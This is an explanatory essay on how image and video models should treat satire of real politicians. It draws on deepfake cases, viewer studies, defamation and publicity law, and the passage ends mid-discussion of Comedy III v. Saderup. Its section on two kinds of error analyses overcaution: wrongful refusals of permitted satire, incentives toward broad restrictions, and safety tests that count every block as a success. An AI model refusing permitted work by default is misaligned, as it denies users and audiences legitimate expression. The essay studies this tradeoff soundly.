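# How image and video models should handle satire and parody of real people

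## What has to be decided

Image and video models are AI systems that turn a written request, sometimes with a reference photo, into a picture or a clip. Some users ask them for jokes about real people in power. Suppose a user asks for thirty seconds of realistic video in which the serving prime minister sits at a desk, looks into the camera and admits to taking bribes from a construction firm. The user says it is a joke and wants the word "parody" in one corner.

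People disagree about this request, and both sides have reasonable arguments. Mocking leaders for corruption is central to political satire, and a prime minister can easily respond in public. But a leader's confession would be major news, the clip would look real, and anyone could crop out the small label.

A similar case began in the Philippines on July 1, 2026, when a Facebook page that regularly posts AI-made clips published a 13-second reel of President Ferdinand Marcos telling the ombudsman, who prosecutes officials, to take up one senator's case first. The reel was labeled "AI Parody". Over the next week other accounts reposted it with the label cropped out, according to VERA Files' fact-check *Video of Marcos instructing Remulla to prioritize case vs Marcoleta is AI* (2026), and the posts drew a combined 990,000 views. The ombudsman had just announced plunder charges against that senator,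 so the clip was pointed as satire and also easy to believe.

### Terms

Satire criticises a person, institution or practice through ridicule, exaggeration or irony. Parody imitates a recognisable person, work or style to comment on it or make fun of it. A single piece can be both. *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* (Cole, 2026) describes a campaign clip that puts Kathy Hochul, the state's governor, and Zohran Mamdani, New York City's mayor, into what looks like a prescription-drug commercial. The clip parodies drug commercials to satirise the two politicians. A caricature exaggerates someone's features, usually in a drawing, so that viewers recognise the person and can also see that the portrait isn't meant to be accurate.

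A person's likeness is the set of features by which others recognise them, including face, body and voice, so a cloned voice uses a likeness even without a picture. A public figure is someone who holds office, is famous, or has entered a public controversy. Courts and companies draw the boundaries of that category differently, and some companies leave them vague. Digital Watch's *MLK estate pushback prompts new Sora 2 guardrails at OpenAI* notes that OpenAI did not specify who counts as a public figure when it wrote new limits on historical figures for its video app Sora 2.

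Photorealistic means looking like a photograph or camera recording of a real event. A deepfake is realistic generated or altered media showing a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. The term includes benign work. In *Freedom of expression meets deepfakes* (2023), the philosopher Alex Barber separates overt deepfakes, whose makers mean the audience to notice the fakery, from covert ones, whose makers hide it. For Barber, the difference lies in how someone presents the deepfake, not in how realistic it is. A flawless fake inside a documentary about fakes is still overt. Photorealistic satire is therefore a coherent category, and a rule cannot exclude it by definition.

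### What generation changes

Cartoonists and impressionists invented speech for leaders long before image and video models existed, but their audiences can see that they are looking at a drawing or an actor. Barber explains why that matters with a distinction from the philosopher Paul Grice. Wet flagstones mean that it has rained only if it really has, while the sentence "it has rained" means the same thing whether or not it is true. A sketch works like the sentence, because it is something a person has chosen to express. A photograph works like the flagstones, as a trace of an event, and a covert deepfake passes for such a trace.

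Viewers often cannot tell AI-generated faces from real photographs. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, showed 110 people real portraits and faces of non-existent people that ChatGPT had generated to match them. Participants recognised only about 20% of the synthetic faces as computer-generated and accepted about 62% of the real photographs as real, so the synthetic faces passed as real more often than the photographs did. When the researchers tested celebrity faces, viewers again could not reliably separate synthetic images from photographs, and knowing the face helped only a little. The study used still images from an older model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for a newer one, warns that its added realism could, without safeguards, allow "more convincing deepfakes".

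Fake images and videos of real people have become more realistic and easier to make. Full Fact's *Video of Italian Prime Minister saying Sharia law won't be allowed* traced a ten-second clip of Giorgia Meloni, speaking English at a podium, to a single still image from a press conference. An impressionist would have needed a costume, a set and some skill. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that users make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's models alone. Most of these presumably have nothing to do with politicians, since the count includes flyers and product photos, but if even one in a million were a deceptive picture of a real person, there would be 3,000 of those every week.

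Much synthetic video also lacks the signature and editor that a newspaper cartoon has. One TikTok video, with over 360,000 views, falsely claimed that the German government had fixed the price of petrol at €3 a litre. The account behind it had an apparently AI-made profile picture and a notice that "All videos are satire". DW's *Content farm videos on Merz, Starmer and Trump* (2025) reported that some commenters took the account's videos as jokes but many took them seriously. An analyst DW interviewed thought advertising-style income was a likelier motive than politics. The false petrol price contains no obvious joke. Anyone can add the word "satire" to a profile, so developers should give the label little weight.

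Captions often get lost. Platforms, screenshots and re-encoding routinely strip the metadata that marks a file as AI-made, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe's creative studio*. Viewers may also miss the tone. A fake resignation speech by Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, was heavily sarcastic, yet WhatsApp users still asked fact-checkers about it, according to Newschecker's *Satirical Deepfake Video Of Justin Trudeau Announcing His Resignation*. Barber describes a much worse case, in which people took an educational film of a staged child kidnapping out of context and passed it off as real. Weeks of rioting followed, and several people died.

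### What the developer can see

An editor weighing the confession video would have the finished clip, the headline above it, the name of whoever made it and a fair idea of the readership, and could ask for changes or print a correction the next day. The model's developer has to decide before anything is published, using the prompt, any photos the user uploaded and, in some products that check the result before showing it, the image itself. The developer doesn't know which account will post the clip, what the caption will say or whether a stranger will crop the corner. A user who writes "this is a joke" is therefore partly making a promise about what other people will do later.

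More context would help, but it isn't always enough. Meta could see the whole Facebook post when it chose to leave up a deepfake of a local politician in Britain. The Oversight Board overturned that decision in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, finding that the video contained hate speech against refugees.

British ministers have rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians on the grounds that there is no failsafe way to tell when AI made a piece of content (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). A developer does not face that problem when deciding what its own model may produce.

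Even where the law doesn't ban an image, the company still has to decide whether its model should make it. The law sets out what a developer must not make and what a speaker may publish, but a speaker's right to publish an image doesn't oblige anyone else to generate it. In the United States, for instance, the First Amendment restrains the government, and a private company may refuse to generate a lawful image just as a newspaper may turn down a lawful cartoon.

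Companies have used that freedom both to restrict such content and to allow it. The content policy for OpenAI's early image model DALL·E, reproduced in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), ruled out politicians altogether and listed "mocking" an individual as harassment. Read literally, that excludes nearly all political satire. CJR's *Cuomo deepfaked himself* recounts that Google and OpenAI still barred images of public figures in 2024, but that a year later AI companies were quietly dropping such limits. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the company's looser approach by arguing that AI lab employees should not be the arbiters of what people may create. That is a good argument against fussy rules, but the company still has to decide whether to permit the confession video.

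### Two errors and who pays for them

Once there is a rule, a product can misapply it in two ways. It can block a request that the rule allows, which is a wrongful refusal, or show the user an image or video that the rule forbids, which is a harmful output. Both definitions take the rule as given. DALL·E's early refusals to draw politicians followed its rule at the time, so they were not wrongful refusals in this sense, even if the rule itself was a mistake.

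A wrongful refusal harms the would-be satirist and an audience that never learns what it missed. The harm can be political. Barber describes the Brazilian comedian Bruno Sartori, who makes deepfakes of anti-democratic politicians and knows that his targets would be glad to see his work grouped with malicious fakes and shut down. A harmful output hurts the person depicted and viewers who believe it. Barber adds that it also harms everyone over time, since each convincing fake makes genuine recordings a little less trustworthy.

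Some of these costs are more visible than others. A harmful output can become a news story that names the developer, whereas a refused user usually just closes the window. This imbalance encourages broad restrictions. Jang (2025) admits in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that they "always feel safest (and easiest!)" and that the jokes and ideas they prevent go uncounted. Competition for users has the opposite effect, which may be part of why the rules loosened.

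Safety tests can also be biased toward blocking. For its Images 2.5 system card, OpenAI tested its safeguards on prompts written to produce forbidden images, so every block counts as a success. Such a test can detect harmful outputs but not wrongful refusals. The card also lists "religious satire" as something to guard against, in the same category as compromising depictions of real people.

### Three complaints

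People may object to the clip of the prime minister's confession because it deceives, because it uses his identity without permission, or because it degrades him. These complaints often arise together, but not always, and they call for different remedies.

Deception is the most familiar of them: viewers come to believe in a confession that never took place. Anything that makes the fakery obvious, and keeps it obvious after the file is shared, addresses this. A label may be less effective than its author hopes, even before anyone crops it out. One fake video showed Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announcing new rules for cars. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) found that influential accounts kept amplifying the video's claims even though it was labelled as AI-generated and fact-checkers had debunked it.

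The identity complaint applies even when no viewer is deceived. In July 2026 Meta launched an image tool that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture without notifying them. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that people should not find "their face has become raw material for someone else's AI experiment", as quoted in Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

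Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at Face Value* that simulating someone's face and voice is a kind of forgery. Suppose you owe a man £50, and he steals your chequebook, forges your signature and pays himself exactly £50. He has still wronged you, because authorising the payment was up to you. On this view, a disclaimer on a deepfake doesn't remove the wrong, just as admitting to the forgery wouldn't make the cheque valid. Drawing is different because an animator's crude caricature of a politician interprets its subject through the animator's own skill, and the politician has no authority to block that.

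The argument is strongest for Kirkpatrick's own case, pornography made in secret, though he concedes that some readers will not share the intuition even there. It is harder to accept for satire of the powerful. It would make a joke about a prime minister wrong in video but permissible in print, even if every viewer knew the video was fake, and it would make one form of criticism depend on the consent of its target. A private citizen's claim to control such uses seems much stronger than a head of government's.

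An image or video can degrade a person without deceiving anyone, so degradation is a separate question. Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) describes how, in October 2025, Donald Trump's critics objected to an AI-generated video of him dumping brown sludge on protesters, while his supporters defended his AI videos as parody and harmless fun. It is hard to imagine anyone mistaking the sludge video for real footage. Bernice King likewise called Sora 2 users' videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr., demeaning, and her complaint would stand even if every viewer knew they were fake. Barber makes the same point about deepfake pornography, which can injure a person's dignity without fooling anybody. But ridicule is supposed to diminish its target, so a rule against everything demeaning would forbid satire. A rule for refusing degrading content therefore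 has to specify which kinds of degradation it covers.

de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, arrives at a slightly different set of questions: whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives, and what its maker intended. Intent is a reasonable thing for a moral philosopher to ask about, but it is the one a developer is worst placed to answer from a prompt.

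Most of the case for refusing to make the confession video depends on whether viewers would take it for fact. If the prime minister agreed to appear in it, the complaint about identity would disappear, but viewers who saw the cropped version would be just as misled. If the user asked for the same confession as a cartoon, it would be equally insulting, but few people would want it refused.

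## Would a viewer take it for fact? Defamation law and what viewers believe

Courts were deciding when a joke amounts to a statement of fact long before AI-generated video existed, mostly in defamation cases. Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, made to others, that harms their reputation. Judges in these cases have identified features by which a sensible audience can recognize satire, and have had to decide how much it matters when some people believe the piece anyway. It makes sense for developers to build on this work, though they may reasonably be stricter than courts.

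### What a claimant has to prove

The rules vary from place to place. The D.C. Circuit's *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, lists the elements under local law. The claimant has to prove that:

- the defendant made a false and defamatory statement about them;
- the defendant published it to someone else;
- the defendant was at least negligent in publishing it; and
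- it caused them actual harm, or harm that the law presumes.

A statement is defamatory if it tends to harm someone professionally or lower their standing in the community. A false accusation of bribery easily qualifies.

The US Constitution makes the negligence element much harder for people in public life to meet. In 1960 the New York Times ran an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that got several details wrong about how the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that a public official can win only by proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court reasoned that people who argue freely about politics will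 inevitably get some facts wrong, and that many would keep quiet if every mistake could get them sued. It later applied the same rule to public figures.

Lawyers call this standard actual malice, a confusing name because spite has nothing to do with it. A publisher who prints a false story about a minister is safe if they honestly believe it but not if they have serious doubts about it, whether they like the minister or loathe him.

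Courts have had to explain why satirists who make up quotations don't automatically act with actual malice. Under a literal reading of the rule they all would, because anyone who makes up a quotation knows that the person never said it.

### Hustler v. Falwell

The inside front cover of *Hustler* magazine's November 1983 issue carried a parody of an advertisement for Campari, an Italian liqueur. In the real advertisements, celebrities talked suggestively about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. The parody used the name and photograph of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, with an invented interview in which his first time was a drunken, incestuous encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labeled it an ad parody not to be taken seriously, and the contents page listed it as fiction.

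Falwell sued the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt, for invasion of privacy, libel (defamation in writing) and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The trial judge threw out the privacy claim. The jury found for *Hustler* on libel because nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts about Falwell or events he took part in. But it also found that *Hustler* and Flynt had deliberately caused him distress, and awarded him $100,000 in compensation plus $50,000 in punitive damages from each of them. An appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that the test was whether the publication was outrageous enough, regardless of whether it stated facts.

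In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. Flynt had testified that he wanted to "assassinate" Falwell's integrity, but the Court held that bad motives do not remove protection from speech about public figures. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that political cartoonists often mean to wound. Thomas Nast's cartoons were a sustained personal attack on William "Boss" Tweed, who ran a corrupt political machine in nineteenth-century New York, and Rehnquist thought American political debate would have been poorer without such work. He conceded that the *Hustler* parody was inferior to those cartoons, but he doubted that any principled standard could separate them. He was sure that "outrageousness" could not, because it would let jurors punish speech they disliked.

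A public figure therefore cannot recover damages for the distress such a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The jury had already found that this parody stated no facts, so Falwell received no damages.

The decision doesn't bind private companies, but Rehnquist's objection to "outrageousness" applies equally to a content policy. A reviewer told to block outrageous depictions of politicians would, like those jurors, probably find jokes about politicians they admire more outrageous than jokes about others.

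*Falwell* is less helpful on pictures that look like evidence. *Hustler* used a photograph of Falwell but put the fiction in the text beside it. Rehnquist's examples of valuable caricature, such as drawings of Theodore Roosevelt's teeth and glasses, were obvious exaggerations. The Court had no reason to consider a photograph that was itself fabricated.

Judges have started to apply these principles to synthetic media. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge in California temporarily blocked a state law on election deepfakes. He wrote that the right to criticise officials still applies now that media can be digitally altered, and that defamation law already gives people depicted in deepfakes a remedy. Whether they would win depends largely on how courts treat satire that looks like news.

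### Satire that some people believed

In 1999, for a Halloween school assignment, a 13-year-old Texan named Christopher Beamon wrote a scary story in which he shot a teacher and two classmates. Juvenile court judge Darlene Whitten ordered him held, and he spent five days in detention. The *Dallas Observer*, an alternative weekly, responded with a made-up news article about a six-year-old, Cindy Bradley, jailed for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The article used the real names of Whitten and the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, and invented quotations for both. It ran under the heading "News" with no satire label. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, several readers, a radio host and a university newspaper believed it.

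Whitten and Isaacks sued for libel. A Texas appeals court thought a jury could find the story believable, but the Supreme Court of Texas ended the case in the newspaper's favour in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004). The justices asked whether a sensible person, taking the whole work in its context, could understand it as stating actual facts. This is usually called the reasonable-reader test, or the reasonable-viewer test for pictures. It makes no difference that some real readers took the story as fact. The reasonable reader is "no dullard", a phrase the justices borrowed from a California case, and judges do not use polls to decide what such a reader thinks.

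The justices then went through the clues that the article was satire. In the story, the authorities put the little girl in ankle shackles because of a disciplinary record that included spraying a boy with pineapple juice. A religious group had the acronym GOOF. The story quoted Isaacks as saying that prosecutors had considered trying her as an adult, "but even in Texas there are some limits". The newspaper had an irreverent tone and had published satire before, and the Beamon case was already famous. A disclaimer would have helped, but it is only one signal among many, so its absence didn't decide the matter. Readers who stopped after a few paragraphs were responsible for their own mistake, because a reasonable reader finishes the article.

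The justices also decided how actual malice applies to satire. The claimant must show that the publisher knew, or recklessly disregarded, that people could reasonably take the piece as stating actual facts. Showing that the publisher knew the quotations were invented isn't enough. The *Observer*'s writer, Rose Farley, testified that she and an editor had discussed whether to fool readers or let them in on the joke, and chose to let them in on it. They made the child six partly because no one could detain a child that young. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case, which left the Texas ruling in place without endorsing it.

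*Farah v. Esquire*, decided by the D.C. Circuit, involved more serious confusion. In May 2011 Joseph Farah's company published a book arguing that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. The next day *Esquire*'s politics blog ran a made-up report that Farah was recalling and pulping all 200,000 copies. According to the complaint, customers asked for refunds and some bookshops pulled the book from their shelves. About ninety minutes after the post went up, *Esquire* added a note explaining that it was satire. Farah and the book's author, Jerome Corsi, sued for more than $100 million.

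Farah and Corsi lost. The judges accepted that satire often fools people at first, citing church leaders who welcomed a Daniel Defoe pamphlet that mocked them and newspapers that reprinted a Benjamin Franklin hoax as news. But they based their decision on what a reasonable reader would conclude after time to reflect. Readers of a politics blog would know that Farah had campaigned on this subject for years and was unlikely to abandon his own book a day after releasing it. They would also notice that the post credited Corsi with a nonexistent book about a "Great Moon Landing Cover-Up" and quoted a company source who swore constantly.

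The case is a favorable precedent for satirists but worrying for a developer, because the fake report apparently cost Farah some sales before people had much time to think about it.

Most of the clues in these two cases would be missing from a short realistic clip. An article has room for a string of absurd details, and readers find it in a publication they know. A ten-second video of a politician speaking at a desk may contain only one sentence. Someone who watches all of it has done everything the Texas justices ask of a reasonable reader, but may still have noticed nothing odd. If a stranger has reposted the clip, the viewer also lacks the original account's history as a clue.

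### Can an absurd setting excuse a believable claim?

The test in *Isaacks* came from an older and more disputed case. In 1979 *Penthouse* published a story about "Charlene", a baton-twirling Miss Wyoming who performs oral sex at the Miss America contest and makes her partner levitate. Kimerli Pring, who had been Miss Wyoming the year before, sued. The jury decided the story was about her and awarded her $26.5 million, which was then the largest libel award on record, according to KING-FM's *Miss Wyoming Wins Lawsuit Against Penthouse Magazine*.

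In *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), a federal appeals court overturned the award. The majority called the story crude and without any redeeming feature, but thought nobody could take it literally because it described something physically impossible in an impossible setting. One judge dissented, arguing that oral sex, unlike levitation, is not fiction, and that a magazine should not escape liability for a believable accusation by adding an unbelievable one.

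The dissent deserves more weight than its defeat suggests. A reader can disbelieve the levitation and still form an impression of how the real Miss Wyoming behaves. The majority might answer that judges who examine a fantasy line by line will nearly always find a line that could be true, and that satire could not survive such treatment. Many sentences in the *Isaacks* report, for instance, would be believable on their own.

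AI video makes the problem more common. Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* describes a clip that shows a New York federal judge as a maniacal Nazi who sent a private equity executive to prison "for being a Republican". No sensible viewer thinks the judge is a Nazi officer, but someone who had never heard of the case might well believe that politics influenced the sentence.

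Germany's highest court dealt with this problem in a photomontage. According to DW's *German Court Limits Photo Manipulation* (2005), the business magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* illustrated a 2000 article about Deutsche Telekom's troubles with a montage of its chairman, Ron Sommer, sitting unconcerned on a huge, crumbling magenta "T", the company's logo. The magazine had put a photograph of his head on another man's body, and everyone could see that the scene was a joke. Sommer objected to changes to his face, not to the joke. He said someone had made his face longer, his cheeks and chin fleshier and his skin paler. The magazine admitted only to stretching the head by about 5%, for technical reasons.

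Two lower courts ruled for Sommer, but in September 2003 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's top civil court, ruled for the magazine. *Chairman Must Put Up With Satirical Photomontage* (Hilger, 2003) summarises the decision. The court thought that a satirical image must be judged as a whole, and that no one expects a realistic portrait in an obvious montage. This is close to the American approach.

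The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this reasoning in *BVerfG 1 BvR 240/04* (2005). People assume that a photograph shows what someone looks like. Readers could tell from the giant "T" that the scene was invented, but they had no sign that the face had been changed, so the altered face was a separate, possibly false claim about Sommer. Freedom of opinion does not protect such false information, even in satire, if viewers cannot recognise the manipulation and so cannot treat it as part of the joke. In its English summary, the court contrasts this with an ordinary caricature drawing, whose distortion is obvious.

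The court sent the case back without finding that the magazine had lied about Sommer's face. Some alterations are too slight to matter, and the lower courts had never established how much of the change was deliberate or whether readers would notice it. Sommer based his claim on the German right of personality, which gives people some control over how others portray them, rather than on defamation. Under that right, it doesn't matter whether the alteration was meant to hurt him or even whether it flatters him.

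A photorealistic image model raises the same issue with almost every picture it makes of a real person. The magazine altered part of a real photograph, whereas the model generates the entire face. Suppose a user asks for a realistic picture of an elderly president riding a dragon and looking frail and confused. Viewers will know the dragon is invented, but they may still conclude that the president's health is failing, which is an important factual claim. Even if the user doesn't ask for frailty, the model might add it by getting his face slightly wrong.

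The German court was concerned with changes that viewers cannot recognise. Extending its reasoning to every realistic AI portrait, on the grounds that none is an accurate photograph, would go too far, because someone who knows that a whole picture is synthetic has less reason to trust the face. The more practical lesson is to look for any claim about the person that viewers would still find believable after discounting the absurd parts.

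### What actual viewers believe

Judges are deciding whether to punish a speaker, so they can disregard readers who were misled, but a developer needs to know how many people are misled in order to predict harm.

The best evidence on written satire comes from a 2019 project by the communication researchers Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, described in Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*. Every two weeks for six months, they identified ten of the most shared false political stories on social media and turned them into claims. They then asked a representative group of more than 800 Americans whether each claim was true and how sure they were. Of the 120 falsehoods, 23 came from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site. For eight of those, at least 15% of Republicans were confident the claim was true. Another nine falsehoods came from The Onion,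 and these fooled Democrats more often than Republicans. Nearly one Democrat in eight was certain that Kellyanne Conway, then a White House counsellor, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

These figures don't show that 15% of people who read a Babylon Bee article believe it, because the researchers chose stories that were already spreading widely and asked about claims instead of showing people the articles. Some respondents may have heard the claim second-hand or found it plausible. But much satire also reaches people second-hand online, without the headline, the site's name or the rest of the jokes. For a developer worried about cropped clips, the survey may be a better guide than an experiment in which everyone sees the original page.

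People also believed jokes that matched what they already thought of the other party. Courts assume a reasonable viewer with no party loyalty, but the people most likely to share a clip of a politician confessing to corruption are those who already suspect him of it.

Studies of deepfakes suggest that the picture would do little to help viewers recognise a fake. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) recorded people's brain activity, eye movements and answers while they watched real and fake videos. None of the three measures reliably distinguished real from fake. With fakes of familiar people, participants were right only about 23% of the time, and they did worse on well-known celebrities than on lesser-known ones. One possible explanation given in the study is that fakes of famous people are better because there is more footage of them to train on. The clips showed only a speaker's head and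 shoulders, which left little background to inspect, and a video of the prime minister's confession would look much the same.

Poor quality used to reveal some fakes. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, ran three studies and found that visible distortions and deepfake artifacts can make a video less credible. That protection presumably weakens as models improve, so developers can hardly rely on visible flaws to alert viewers.

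Two studies suggest that video is not uniquely deceptive. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made new political deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as credible as the same sort of misinformation in text or audio. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports an experiment with 443 people in which homemade deepfakes planted false memories of invented political scandals. In some cases the deepfakes cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they did not consistently work better than plain text.

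Both experiments tested fakes meant to deceive, and a false news report in text gives readers no more warning than a false video. The finding that false text misleads people as much as false video therefore doesn't show that a video model can be as permissive with satire as a word processor. A satirist is usually choosing between a realistic clip and something visibly a joke, such as a cartoon or a sketch. We can't tell from the experiments how those compare, although there is little reason to think that a cartoon would plant memories of a real confession.

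A fake may damage someone's reputation even when viewers don't believe it. In research covered by PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made viewers less likely to think that fake videos of politicians were real but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had mostly faded by the end of the week. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* makes a similar point about "foefakes", which put an opponent in an obviously fictional scene, for instance as Darth Vader. Foefakes don't deceive anyone in the usual sense, but they may still shape how people see the target.

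Political satire is meant to lower its target's standing, so that effect isn't a reason to block it. After *Falwell*, an American politician cannot win damages for lost standing unless the piece also makes a false statement of fact.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases (about 53% if four financial scams are excluded). These 39 included uses such as parody, satire and openly translated speeches. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

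These numbers are good evidence against treating every political deepfake as an attack on an election. They are much weaker evidence about what viewers believed, because Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the cases by what the makers apparently intended, and the two can differ. In one of their examples, Donald Trump shared pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, and some of the images of fans came from a post labeled "satire". The database also covers only cases that someone noticed and reported, and image generation has changed a lot since 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, and they found that one video in the database used a hired actor instead of AI.

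Much of the satire people make would pass the courts' test. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) looked at AI images that turned up in TikTok and Instagram searches for Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Most of the satire was photorealistic but showed scenes too unlikely to be mistaken for real, typically something like a leader as a toddler. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone instead of attacking them, to limit the legal and reputational risk. A developer that banned all realistic pictures of politicians would therefore block a lot of material that fools almost nobody.

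### The same confession, drawn and filmed

Suppose the user from the opening example invents a one-line confession for the prime minister: "I took the money, and the firm got the bridge." He asks for it first as a newspaper cartoon and then as a realistic video.

In the cartoon, the prime minister has banknotes sticking out of his sleeves and a bridge is collapsing behind him. No reasonable viewer thinks he said the line, because viewers know that cartoonists write their subjects' words. The cartoon expresses an opinion, roughly that the firm controls him. If newspapers have already reported that the firm gave his party money and then won the contract, the artist is commenting on known facts, and American courts generally protect such commentary.

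A drawing can still be defamatory. The D.C. Circuit notes in *Farah* that an opinion can lose its protection if it implies defamatory facts that the audience hasn't been told. If nobody had connected the prime minister with the firm, and the cartoon gave a date and a sum, viewers might reasonably suppose that the artist knew facts they didn't. The prime minister would still have to prove actual malice to win in the United States.

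The video shows the prime minister in his office, speaking the same line into the camera in his own voice. To a viewer, it looks like a recording of him saying it. The clip contains no banknotes, falling bridge or other absurd detail that a viewer might notice on reflection. The word "parody" in the corner would count in the user's favour, but only as one signal among several, and it would be missing from a cropped copy.

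On balance, a reasonable viewer could take this clip as fact, although the user's lawyer does have an argument against that. In *Farah*, the judges thought it inconceivable that a campaigner would suddenly disown his own book, and it is at least as hard to imagine a prime minister casually admitting a crime on camera. A sensible viewer might also wonder why no newspaper had mentioned it. This could persuade a court, particularly if the user posted the clip on a well-known comedy account. But *Esquire*'s readers had only the magazine's word for Farah's change of heart, whereas people who see the video think they are watching the confession itself, and politicians do sometimes admit to things.

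The prime minister would then need to show that the user knew this or recklessly disregarded it. The request itself could be evidence. Farley and her colleagues at the *Observer* added absurd details so that readers would get the joke, whereas a user who asks for official-looking lighting, a flag in the right place and nothing silly is asking for such clues to be left out.

The user could keep the realism and still make the joke safe by changing what happens. The prime minister might sing the line while builders shovel cash through the window and the bridge falls into the river behind him. That would satisfy the *Pring* majority. Under the Sommer decision, the test would be what remains once the singing and the shovels are discounted, which seems to be the opinion that the cartoon expressed. The result would be different if he sang a real civil servant's name and a bank account number.

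### The developer's own liability

Courts have settled very little about when a developer is liable for defamatory output. The best-known American ruling is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not believe the accusation, so a reasonable reader in his place would not have taken it as fact. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice, and he had suffered no damage.

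The ruling does not bind other courts, and its reasoning fits satirical video poorly. ChatGPT showed its warnings alongside the false text to the only person who read it. Someone who requests a fake confession also knows it is fake, but if he posts the clip, other people will see it without the app's warnings and may believe it. The prime minister would probably sue the user first. To hold the developer liable, he would have to persuade a court that it shared responsibility for what the user published.

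A head of government suing a developer over a fake clip would have to prove actual malice, which is difficult when none of the developer's employees ever saw the clip. A private person would usually have to prove only negligence, and could cite weak safeguards or ignored complaints as evidence. So a developer probably takes a greater legal risk with a realistic fake of a private person than with one of a head of government.

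## Whose identity is it? Publicity rights and the defence of parody

Someone who loses a defamation case because nobody could have believed the joke may still have a claim over the use of their face or voice. In the United States this claim comes from the right of publicity, a person's right to control certain, mainly commercial, uses of their name and likeness. The law firm Wiley's guide *Is This Real?* describes it as protection against unauthorised commercial appropriation of someone's identifying attributes. The claimant doesn't have to prove a false statement or a damaged reputation. If a bakery prints a film star's portrait on its bread wrappers without her permission, she can sue even if the portrait is flattering and she does eat the bread.

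The right can also cover imitation. When Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to copy her voice. The agency had permission to use the song, and it never showed Midler's face or mentioned her name. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court let her sue anyway, because the agency had deliberately imitated a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. Voice-cloning models can now produce this kind of imitation without a human singer.

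The right of publicity comes from state law, and Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that most, but not all, states recognise some version of it. Copyright law has built-in protections for speech, including fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as criticism. Peles explains that publicity law has no such system. Applied literally, it could let a pop star block a mug that carries an unflattering caricature. American judges have had to find the right's limits in the First Amendment, and they don't all use the same method.

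### When a likeness becomes something new

The company Cardtoons made trading cards that caricatured active baseball players and mocked their pay and egos. Barry Bonds became "Treasury Bonds". The players' association objected that Cardtoons had no licence. In *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996), a federal appeals court agreed that the cards infringed Oklahoma's publicity statute but held that the First Amendment protected them. The judges weighed the value of the speech directly against the reasons for having a publicity right. They reasoned that players would still earn plenty from ordinary cards, and that requiring consent would amount to suppression because few celebrities would license mockery of themselves.

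Five years later the California Supreme Court replaced this open-ended weighing with a test. Gary Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges, a slapstick film trio, in charcoal and sold the drawing as prints and on T-shirts. All three men were dead, and the company that owned their rights sued. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001) the court borrowed the idea of transformative use from copyright law. A use is transformative if it adds enough new expression or meaning to be more than a copy of the original work or, in publicity cases, of the likeness. A judge has to decide whether the likeness is raw material for a new work or "the very sum and substance" of it. In close cases the judge can also consider whether the work sells mainly because of the celebrity's fame.

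Saderup lost. The justices acknowledged his skill but found only a conventional portrait. They contrasted it with Andy Warhol's silkscreens of celebrities, which in their view used distortion and context to comment on fame. They also noted that parodies are poor substitutes for ordinary portraits and so do little harm to the market the right protects.

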